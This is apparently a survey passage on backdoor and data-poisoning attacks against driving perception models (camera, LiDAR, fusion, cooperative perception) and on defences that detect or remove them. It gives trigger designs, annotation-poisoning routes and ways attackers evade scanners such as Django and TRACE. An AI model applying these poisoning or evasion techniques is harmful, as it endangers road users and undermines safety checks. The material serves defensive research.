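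Some attackers do design a trigger for each sensor. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) targets networks that label pixels using an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The attacker places the trigger on one object and relabels only that object's pixels. A cartoon picture, converted to grey for the thermal image, can activate the backdoor, but a pair of patterns optimised together worked better. The thermal pattern is a plain checkerboard because the attacker would have to build it from heating devices or cooling materials. Building two matching triggers is extra work, but MOBA's result suggests that an attacker can sometimes avoid it.

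MVX-Net is also a fairly favorable case for the claim that fusion protects against backdoors. It ignores image features that have no matching LiDAR point, so it can't detect a car from the camera alone. Detectors that fuse the sensors in a top-down view, such as BEVFusion, keep those features, which makes the camera less dependent on LiDAR. Backdoors seem to be untested in these detectors and in those that fuse the sensors with transformers.

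Test-time attacks on untampered models provide indirect evidence. According to *SABER* (2025), earlier studies found that top-down representations and input from several frames generally make camera detectors more robust to altered pixels. But other attacks have fooled camera-LiDAR detectors by optimising an object's shape and surface pattern together. Neither finding shows what a top-down detector would learn from poisoned annotations.

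### Two detectors and a voting rule

In decision-level fusion, a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each produce their own list of objects, and a fixed rule combines the lists. Because the rule isn't learned, poisoned data can't make it ignore a sensor. This type of fusion therefore seems the most likely to protect against backdoors, but how much it helps depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose two detectors each have a backdoor that works 90% of the time, independently of the other. If the vehicle reports an object when either detector finds one, the attacker can hide a car only when both backdoors work, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The attacker can make a false car appear when at least one works, or 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the time. If the vehicle reports an object only when both detectors find one, hiding a car works 99% of the time and making a false one appear works 81% of the time.

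The next table also covers an attacker who compromises only the LiDAR detector. Its figures are based on an assumed clean camera detector that misses 5% of real cars and confirms 5% of false ones.

| Rule | Detectors with a backdoor | Disappearance (%) | False appearance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report if either detector finds an object | Both | 81 | 99 |
| | LiDAR only | 4.5 | 90.5 |
| Report only if both find it | Both | 99 | 81 |
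| | LiDAR only | 90.5 | 4.5 |

If an attacker reaches only one detector, the right fusion rule cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 4.5%. That reduction applies to only one of the attacker's two goals, hiding a real car or creating a false one, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose the other. The designer has to decide whether missing a car or braking for a false one is worse, and the answer probably depends on the situation.

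A third detector, for example one that uses radar, would allow a majority vote. If all three had a backdoor that worked 90% of the time, the attacker would win when at least two worked:

$$3\times0.9^2\times0.1+0.9^3=0.972.$$

This is worse than relying on one detector, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If the attack succeeded against each detector 30% of the time, it would succeed against the vote only 21.6% of the time.

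Voting on whether an object exists also doesn't determine its size. If the camera detector reports a car 4 metres long and the LiDAR detector reports one 2 metres long, both have detected a car, but the software still has to choose which box to use.

### When both detectors fail for the same reason

The 81% figure is correct only if the two backdoors succeed independently, so it may understate the attacker's chance of success. If both worked on exactly the same cars, they would succeed together 90% of the time.

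Correlation between the detectors' misses matters much more in ordinary safety calculations. Suppose each detector misses 1% of cars, independently of the other. The developer would then expect both to miss the same car once in 10,000 times. Suppose also that one car in a thousand carries a trigger that hides it from both detectors 81% of the time. This adds 8.1 joint misses per 10,000 cars, which brings the total to about nine times the developer's estimate, and tests on clean data would not reveal the difference.

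An attacker can create such a trigger most directly through shared annotations. A developer may draw one 3D box around a car and project it into the photograph to get the camera detector's label. If a dishonest annotator deletes the 3D box of every car with a roof bag, those cars lose their labels in both the LiDAR and camera training sets, while the bag still appears in the data, so the same deletions poison both detectors.

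Poisoning both detectors works best with a real object that both sensors recorded. If the attacker inserts points into the LiDAR file, as in MOBA, the camera image doesn't contain the trigger. The camera detector then trains on ordinary cars with missing boxes, which might lower its accuracy but wouldn't teach it to respond to the plate. To poison both detectors digitally, the attacker has to edit both recordings consistently.

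Even without a shared annotation file, the camera and LiDAR detectors may not be independent. One contractor may supply pretrained weights for both. A developer may also use the LiDAR detector to label camera images automatically, so errors caused by a backdoor in the LiDAR detector can pass to the camera detector through those labels. Using different network architectures or sensor makers would not prevent either problem.

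Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together isn't the product of their separate probabilities. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause makes several elements fail. Developers who rely on two elements being independent must analyse how they could fail together. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and cybersecurity falls under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, but the same reasoning applies to a poisoned annotation file. For a perception system, the analysis would have to trace where the data, labels and weights came from as well as how the sensors are wired and powered.

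### Checking over several frames

A vehicle also combines information over time, using a tracker that links detections from successive frames and typically ignores an object until it has appeared more than once. Whether this helps also depends on how failures in different frames are related.

If a LiDAR sensor scans ten times a second and a car is in view for three seconds on each approach, the detector has 30 frames in which to find it. A backdoor that hides the car in 90% of frames leaves about three detections per approach on average. If the tracker accepts a car after two detections in a row, and the backdoor succeeds or fails independently in each frame, the tracker never accepts the car in 77% of approaches. If the backdoor instead works throughout nine approaches out of ten and fails throughout the tenth, the tracker never accepts the car in 90% of approaches. Neighbouring frames show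 nearly the same view of the same trigger, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

A tracker that is already tracking the car may keep it for a few frames without a detection. This protects against brief failures, but with a 90% failure rate, five misses in a row would soon occur.

Published per-frame success rates aren't enough to determine how often a tracker would lose a car, because that also depends on the order of the misses and how the success rate changes with distance. If MOBA's dip to 80% success at medium range is real, a tracker would sometimes receive a box of the right size as the vehicle approached.

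Backdoors in driving trackers also seem to be untested. The nearest result comes from *BadDreamer* (2026), which attacks a video world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop so that other software can plan a path. The attacker fine-tunes the model on samples in which the trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, is erased. The attack succeeded 92.5% of the time in the world model and 86.2% of the time end to end, meaning that it also affected the planned driving. A rider in blue clothes set off the end-to-end effect 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle did so 31.4% of the time. Using video didn't prevent the model from learning a false rule about how the scene would continue.

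An attacker can make time part of the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a set of paths that several other cars drive, and the victims are five driving agents that were trained on recorded data and choose the vehicle's actions directly. Observing more frames helps such an agent recognise the trigger, and comparing sensors would not reveal a false object, because the cars are real and do drive those paths. However, the attacker has to coordinate several vehicles and add training examples to keep similar but harmless traffic from activating the backdoor.

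### When the other sensor belongs to someone else

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what they detect, so a car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. They can exchange finished boxes or, to preserve more information, the internal features of their networks. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) writes the second version as

$$\hat y=h\big(\mathrm{fuse}(f_{\text{ego}},\{\Phi(f_k)\}_{k\neq\text{ego}})\big),$$

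where $f_{\text{ego}}$ is the receiving vehicle's own features, $f_k$ is what vehicle $k$ sends, Φ translates those features into a common format, and $h$ predicts the objects. Each additional vehicle is another source of evidence, but also another possible attacker. Digital signatures can confirm which vehicle sent a message, but don't help if that vehicle's software is compromised.

Parsons and Li (2025) describe a backdoor attack of this kind, BadMDA, which exploits domain adaptation, the further training that fits a model to new conditions or to features from unfamiliar vehicles. While the victim's model adapts, a malicious vehicle in the network sends it crafted feature maps. These plant a backdoor that later makes objects disappear, without the attacker altering any annotations. The malicious vehicle serves as an additional sensor for the victim, which gives the attacker a way to influence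 training that would not exist if the victim worked alone.

BadMDA's attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and some of its internal features, which Parsons and Li consider unrealistic for mainstream automated driving. *CP-uniGuard* (2025), a paper on defences, assumes an attacker can have this knowledge, because every participant has a copy of the shared model and a malicious one can inspect its own. That is convincing if all the vehicles run the same network. But domain adaptation is used partly because different manufacturers' networks produce features that don't match, and in that case an attacker who owns one vehicle learns less about another.

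The two conditions can still occur together, because identical networks may need to adapt to a new environment. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Move What Matters*, call fast adaptation across diverse environments a fundamental challenge for cooperative perception. They also found that directly applying standard lightweight fine-tuning methods makes performance much worse. If vehicles adapt often, or with data from their neighbours, BadMDA's attacker will have more opportunities.

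Defences against a malicious participant usually discount whoever disagrees. According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a defence called ROBOSAC repeatedly picks random groups of neighbours and compares the combined result with what the vehicle perceives alone. If one of five neighbours is malicious, a random pair excludes the attacker 60% of the time, so the vehicle will usually find a clean pair within a few attempts.

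This defence assumes that the vehicle's own perception is sound, but a backdoor undermines that perception. If the vehicle's detector has learned to miss a car with a roof bag, honest neighbours who report the car will appear wrong. The defence may then select neighbours with the same backdoor.

Recent test-time attacks, which don't plant backdoors, give indirect evidence that consensus can fail:

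- In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), the attacker builds an object whose LiDAR returns mislead one honest vehicle because of its viewing angle. The others see the object from angles that don't cause the error, so the defence blames and discounts the honest vehicle.
- *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers an attacker who also corrupts the receiving vehicle's own features without its knowledge, which removes the trusted reference that ROBOSAC needs.
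- In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a malicious participant alters another car's apparent position and heading over consecutive frames. A gradual change of this kind could look like ordinary movement to a tracker.

These attacks show that agreement among several observers is useful only if the attacker can't influence which observer looks like the outlier. None of them shows how often a backdoor would survive the same defences.

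### What a decisive experiment would compare

The published results can't show how much protection fusion adds, because the attacks differ in trigger, goal and scoring as well as in the sensors used. A better experiment would train five systems on the same recordings: a camera detector, a LiDAR detector, a feature-level fusion network like MVX-Net, a network that fuses features in a bird's-eye view like BEVFusion, and the two single-sensor detectors combined by a voting rule. It would test each system against a camera trigger, a LiDAR trigger and a physical object visible to both sensors, with separate tests for making real objects disappear and making false ones appear.

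Experiments should mainly report how much poisoned data an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, since this reflects the attacker's effort more closely than the success rate at a single, generous poisoning rate. They should test a range of poisoning rates starting at zero, to measure how much damage the trigger does to a system that hasn't been poisoned. Repeating each training run would separate the effect of fusion from chance.

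The comparison should test the voting system both with detectors trained on the same annotations and with detectors trained on separate recordings labeled by separate teams. If the attacker poisons only one supplier's data, the difference between the two versions would show how much of the protection comes from independent data rather than from the second sensor.

The test set would also have to be much larger than MOBA's appears to be. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 independent cases per condition. Successive frames of one approach aren't independent, so each condition would need about 200 separate approaches. These would also show how often a tracker loses the car.

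## Finding and removing backdoors in detectors

Many backdoor defences for classifiers assume that a model gives one answer per picture. One example is TeCo, from *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to a picture at increasing strength and records the strength at which each one changes the label. TeCo treats a large spread in these strengths as a sign of a trigger, because a trigger may withstand one corruption and fail under another. On a clean picture, three corruptions might change the label at strengths 3, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.5. On a picture with a trigger, they might change it at 1, 5 and 2, a standard deviation of 1.7.

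A detector might return ten boxes for the same picture. Blur will remove some of them whether or not there is a trigger, and a backdoor that hides a car leaves no label to watch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, tried TeCo and three other classifier defences on backdoored detectors. On COCO, their average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60. (AUROC is the probability that a defence finds a random triggered image more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

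The same difficulty exists inside the network. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined the raw boxes that a backdoored detector produced around one object, before non-maximum suppression. The trigger strongly raised the probability of the attacker's class in only about ten of 84 boxes. In the others, the increase was no more than $10^{-10}$ on average. A defence that averages over all 84 boxes therefore mostly measures boxes that the trigger barely affects.

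### Screening the data before training

A developer who trains on outside data can check it for poisoned samples before training. Deleted boxes are the easiest to find. The roof-object attack on LiDAR detectors poisoned 14% of the scans, so a reviewer who opens 20 scans at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one car with a roof load and no box. The reviewer may still mistake the missing box for an accidental labeling error, as Luo and colleagues expect to happen with their zero-size boxes. A trusted network could flag such cases automatically, as with segmentation labels.

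Smaller amounts of poison are harder to find by sampling. TransCAB poisoned 20 of 14,041 images, so a reviewer would need to open about 2,100 to have the same 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Even then, the reviewer would see the error only after resizing the image.

Checking the labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack such as Mirage. A reviewer would have to notice that the same odd cluster of points keeps appearing on cars.

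In federated learning, the developer has no dataset to inspect, because many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only gradients for updating the model's weights. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a few compromised participants can use these gradients to plant a backdoor in a detector, and proposes a defence.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

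A customer who receives only a finished model can search for a trigger that it responds to. For a classifier $f$, the search looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that turn pictures of one class into a target class $t$:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes p),\,t\big)\Big]+\beta\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The defender searches for a patch using an objective with two terms, one that rewards changing the label and one that keeps the patch small. The defender repeats this search for every pair of classes. If one pair needs an unusually small patch, the model probably has a backdoor.

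Adapting trigger search to a detector by averaging the loss over all the boxes near an object can make the attacker's real trigger look like a poor solution. Suppose the trigger brings ten of 84 boxes to a confidence of 0.9 in the target class and leaves the rest at $10^{-10}$. The loss is about 0.1 for each of the ten and 23 for each of the others, so the average is about 20. With disappearance attacks, the average loss can instead be low before the search has hidden anything. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, 85% of the nearby boxes already had high confidence in "background" without the trigger.

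Django gives each box $k$ its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\,\mathrm{IoU}_k\;\phi\big(p_k^{\gamma};\mu,\sigma\big)\,\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the box's probability for the target class, $\mathrm{IoU}_k$ is its overlap with the real object, $\gamma$ is a fixed exponent and φ is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The centre starts at 0.1 and moves up as the search proceeds. Boxes that are close to changing class get the most weight, while those that have already changed get less.

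COCO's 80 classes make 6,320 ordered pairs of classes, too many to search one by one. Django therefore shortlists pairs by first running clean images through the model, because a backdoored model often slightly favours the attacker's class even without the trigger. This left an average of 93 pairs on COCO, and across the three datasets the shortlist included the right pair for at least 88% of the backdoored models.

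The 168 test models came from TrojAI, a competition to find backdoored models. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the competition, and rounds 10 and 13 covered object detectors. The table shows Django's results. Shen and colleagues report precision but not false alarms, so the fourth column is an estimate that assumes equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. DOTA contains aerial images, and SSD is an older single-pass detector.

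| Data | Detector | Backdoored models found (%) | Clean models flagged (%, estimated) | AUROC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | SSD | 100 | 25 | 0.92 | 861 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 75 | 13 | 0.88 | 2,129 |
| | DETR | 88 | 13 | 0.92 | 229 |
| DOTA | SSD | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 678 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 100 | 25 | 0.92 | 1,425 |
| COCO | SSD | 89 | 3 | 0.93 | 1,476 |

Six older methods had lower AUROCs in every row. However, the groups outside COCO were small, so one clean model can change the false-alarm rate by several points. Django needs the model's weights and ten clean images per class, and it assumes the trigger is a fixed polygon.

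Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Django works. Because Django's weights depend on confidence, this attacker trains the detector to be only barely confident in the false class. Django detected models trained towards a confidence of 0.8 or 0.6, but missed one trained towards 0.51. That backdoor worked 100% of the time when the victim's confidence threshold was 0.1, 57% at 0.6, and 4% at 0.8. The attacker can therefore evade the scan, but the attack then works reliably only if the victim accepts low-confidence detections.

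*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to triggers that create or move boxes. A 300 × 300 pixel image has about two billion possible boxes, but SSD proposes only 8,732, and one of these is usually close to any given location. Moving a box amounts to two class changes, in which the original box becomes background and another box that was background becomes visible. ODSCAN first pushes all the candidate boxes towards the target class for a few steps, then concentrates on the ones that respond.

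A trigger search can also flag clean detectors, because an optimised patch may fool an unpoisoned detector on more than half the test images. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so it also checks the confidence of the resulting boxes. Like Django, ODSCAN needs the detector's weights, along with about 20 clean images per class.

ODSCAN came first in TrojAI's round 13 with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up, and took about seven minutes per model. It came second in round 10 with 0.951. Methods that learn to recognise backdoored weights from examples had an advantage in round 10 because all the models shared one dataset and two architectures. On round 13's more varied models, the best such method scored 0.694.

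Even a good scanner would raise many false alarms if backdoors were rare. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would be right about only 8% of the models it flagged.

### Looking for side effects of the poisoning

Other scanners look for side effects of the poisoning without reconstructing the trigger. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) compares the scores that the two stages of Faster R-CNN and similar detectors give each region. If a backdoor affects only the second stage, the two scores should differ near a trigger. The method discards small differences and flags the model if the average of the rest exceeds 0.58.

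The threshold separated four clean detectors, which averaged 0.46 to 0.55, from four backdoored ones, which averaged 0.61 to 0.72. But the published algorithm takes triggered images as input, although the defender is supposed to have only clean ones. A defender who already had triggered images would have little need for a scanner. The tests covered only attacks that make objects disappear, and none involved an attacker who trained the two stages to agree.

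Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, use clean images alone. Their scanner, DistScan, counts the classes of all the boxes a detector proposes before non-maximum suppression, excluding those with a confidence below 0.0005. In a clean model, the proportions roughly match how often each class appears in the training data, while poisoning shifts them. DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

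$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $P_c$ is the share of class $c$ among the proposed boxes and $Q_c$ its share in the training data. Suppose the training objects are 50% cars, 30% people and 20% bicycles. If a model's proposals are 49%, 31% and 20%, the divergence is 0.00007. If a backdoor that turns objects into people shifts them to 40%, 45% and 15%, it is 0.012.

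The defender needs the proposed boxes, a few hundred clean images or crops, and the training set's class counts, but not the model's weights. A supplier who refuses to share the dataset might still share the counts, though a dishonest one could alter them.

Wang and colleagues tested 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, using three attacks that affect the whole scene: SPONGE, BLINDING and BadDet's global misclassification. The table compares DistScan with Zhang's method on Faster R-CNN. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored models found, then the percentage of clean models wrongly flagged.

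| Attack | Data | DistScan | Disagreement between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | VOC | 94 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| | COCO | 83 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BLINDING | VOC | 100 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| | COCO | 89 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Global misclassification | VOC | 83 / 0 | 89 / 17 |
| | COCO | 100 / 0 | 83 / 67 |

ODSCAN classified every model as clean on both detectors. It searches for a small solid-coloured patch that turns one particular class into another, and these attacks have no such pair of classes. Zhang's method had an AUROC of 0.00 on SPONGE, which means that every backdoored model showed less disagreement than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether a high or low score indicates a backdoor.

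The evaluation of DistScan somewhat favours the method. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the models they were testing, although they also describe a way to set it from clean models alone. Each setting had only 18 clean models, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. They also kept only backdoored models whose mAP on triggered images fell below 5%. This would have excluded all of Chan and colleagues' own global attacks, which left mAP at 17% or more, and weaker backdoors may shift the class counts less.

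DistScan averaged an AUROC of 0.87 on BadDet's other three attacks and two more detectors, compared with 0.73 for Zhang's method and 0.58 for ODSCAN. Raising the confidence cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered DistScan's accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%. The clean models differed only in learning rate, batch size and random seed, so these tests don't show whether DistScan would falsely flag a clean model that was deliberately trained on more examples of rare classes. The main tests also don't include an attacker who knows about DistScan and penalises any shift in the class counts during training.

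### Checking images at run time

Detector Cleanse, a run-time defence that Chan and colleagues proposed with BadDet, examines each image as it arrives. It overlays features from clean objects on each detected object and measures the entropy of the predicted class, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. The overlay should make an ordinary object, such as a car, harder to recognise and so raise the entropy. If the detector still confidently reports a person whatever features are overlaid, a trigger may be responsible.

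Zhang, Wang and colleagues retested Detector Cleanse on COCO and found an average AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the detector. They object that its rules require the defender to know the details of the attack. Detector Cleanse also missed most of the images with CIS-BA's umbrella trigger.

Their own defence, TRACE, needs only the detector's output and some public pictures. It makes two checks:

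1. It blends the image with about 30 different backgrounds at low opacity. A real object's confidence varies with its surroundings, but a false object created by a trigger keeps almost the same confidence.
2. It pastes stop signs at random positions in 50 copies of the image. Detectors normally recognise stop signs almost anywhere, but a disappearance trigger suppresses detections around it. If a pasted sign covers the trigger, the hidden object reappears.

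The first check would also flag real stop signs, which are just as stable, so TRACE compares the stable objects with reference pictures of their class. It then combines the variation from both checks into one score.

Across seven attacks on COCO, TRACE's average AUROC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. It did worst, at 0.75 to 0.82, on a backdoor triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together.

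A vehicle would need a very low false-alarm rate, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. At 30 images a second, a rate of 1% would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. TRACE also runs the detector about 80 times per image. At the 5.1 milliseconds per run measured earlier for YOLOv5 on a fast graphics card, that takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres.

To test TRACE against an attacker who knows about it, Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that makes triggered and clean images vary equally under both checks. Their figures for disappearance attacks suggest that such an attacker can evade TRACE and still succeed often, though they conclude that the term reduces the attack's success too much. With a weak version of the term, the attack succeeded 89% of the time and TRACE's AUROC was 0.85. With a stronger version, the attack still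 succeeded 75% of the time and the AUROC fell to 0.58, close to guessing. This attacker has to control the training run, so the result doesn't apply to someone who can only poison data.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

A moving vehicle can't simply discard suspicious images. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, try to remove the trigger and keep the rest of the scene. (They are not the Zeng and colleagues behind Narcissus.) Their method makes 45 copies of the image, using 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths, and repairs each copy with an image-generating model. It then runs the detector on all the copies and groups boxes of the same class that lie close together. The distance between two boxes is

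$$D=(1-\mathrm{IoU})+\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2\big)},$$

where Δx and Δy are the distances between their centres as fractions of the image's width and height. In general, a group survives only if about ten boxes agree, and ODPure then keeps its most confident box. A real car might appear in 35 copies, while a false one that appears in six would be dropped.

The next table gives attack success rates (%) on COCO before and after cleaning. The chessboard is BadDet's usual trigger. Zeng and colleagues chose the white square and the Pokéball to represent an attacker who knows about ODPure. The white square has little detail for the corruptions to destroy, and the repair model might treat the Pokéball as a real object and restore it.

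| Attack | Detector | Chessboard | Pokéball | White square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | YOLOv5 | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.4 → 31.1 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 91.9 → 16.3 | 90.9 → 34.9 | 91.1 → 70.9 |
| Disappearance | YOLOv5 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| | Faster R-CNN | 81.7 → 28.0 | 76.1 → 21.3 | 86.6 → 38.5 |
| Appearance | YOLOv5 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 29.2 | 88.2 → 57.0 |
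| | Faster R-CNN | 95.4 → 0.0 | 97.6 → 12.0 | 92.6 → 51.2 |

ODPure works well against the chessboard trigger, and mAP after cleaning stayed within three points of the clean score. Against the white square, Zeng and colleagues write that it cut attack success by over 60%, but their detailed results on COCO and VOC show reductions of only 22% to 56%. The comparison is fairest for appearance attacks, where all the triggers measured 15 × 15 pixels. In those attacks, changing the chessboard to a white square raised the success rate after cleaning from zero to more than 50%. Since an attacker can make that change without giving anything up, the chessboard results are weak evidence that ODPure would stop a determined attacker. An attacker could also train the backdoor on corrupted and repaired images, which Zeng and colleagues didn't test.

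ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest using it to check recordings or clean datasets until faster image generators are available. Cleaning COCO's roughly 118,000 training images would take about 20 days on the single graphics card they used. Cleaning the pixels also wouldn't correct falsified annotations.

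A single corruption may provide most of the full method's benefit. With only a moderate blur, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 25% for the full method. But Zeng and colleagues chose this blur because it had worked best against that trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which corruption to choose.

### Repairing the model

If a customer suspects a backdoor, the simplest repair is to train the detector further on clean data, but some of BadDet's backdoors survived this. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so the training loss doesn't directly penalise the detector's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if the weights that produce it change for other reasons.

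Zhang randomly reinitializes the stage of the detector that seems to contain the backdoor, then trains the whole network on clean images. Zhang tested this defense against Luo and colleagues' white patch attack. The scores are mAP under COCO's stricter convention, first on clean images and then on triggered ones.

| Detector | With backdoor | After ordinary clean training | After reset and training |
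|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.7 / 8.8 | 28.1 / 14.9 | 28.5 / 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 36.7 / 9.5 | 30.8 / 14.9 | 29.1 / 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.3 / 9.8 | 31.3 / 16.4 | 30.1 / 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 38.4 / 10.5 | 32.3 / 17.1 | 31.8 / 31.8 |

The abstract reports a 90% improvement in backdoor removal and a loss of less than 4% on clean data. The 90% matches the relative increase in mAP on triggered images over ordinary training (28.5 is 91% more than 14.9), so it isn't the share of backdoors removed. The reported loss on clean data doesn't match the table, where the repaired detectors lost five to eight points on clean images.

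The results in the last column are also implausibly good. After the reset, each detector's clean and triggered scores match to three decimal places, overall and for small, medium and large objects separately. The white patch covers part of each object, so it lowered mAP even on Luo and colleagues' unpoisoned detectors. A repaired detector should show a similar loss, so the table may contain the same measurement twice. The reset may well work, but it needs an independent test.

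Zhang says only that the clean dataset is small. Its size matters because training on a hundredth of the clean images hardly weakened BadSeg's segmentation backdoor. A hundredth of COCO is about 1,200 images. Dunnett and colleagues tested defences against BadDet+ with 50 and 100 clean images, which is closer to the number a small customer could check by hand.

### LiDAR, segmentation and sensor fusion

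All these defences are for camera detectors, and far fewer exist for the other models. The six classifier defences adapted for segmentation, described earlier, were unreliable. For LiDAR, adding correctly labelled cars with roof loads to the training data weakened the roof-object attack only modestly. Parsons and Li discuss how well existing defences might work against Mirage, but didn't test them.

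Some of the camera methods could in principle be adapted to LiDAR. LiDAR detectors also propose many boxes before discarding overlapping ones, so a defender could count the classes of these boxes, as DistScan does. That might reveal a backdoor that turns pedestrians into cars. It would probably miss one that shrinks boxes, as in MOBA, because the class stays the same and Wang and colleagues deliberately ignore box size and position. Trigger reconstruction would need a new search space. Cheng and colleagues search for a flat polygon of pixels, but a LiDAR trigger is a set of points that a real surface must be able to return.

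Chaturvedi and colleagues tried to defend fused detectors against BadFusion with noise, compression and regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. None of these defences is specific to sensor fusion. BadFusion's trigger is a plain patch, the kind that best survived ODPure's corruptions, so cleaning the camera image may not remove it. Cleaning the image would have no effect on MOBA's trigger, which is only in the LiDAR data.
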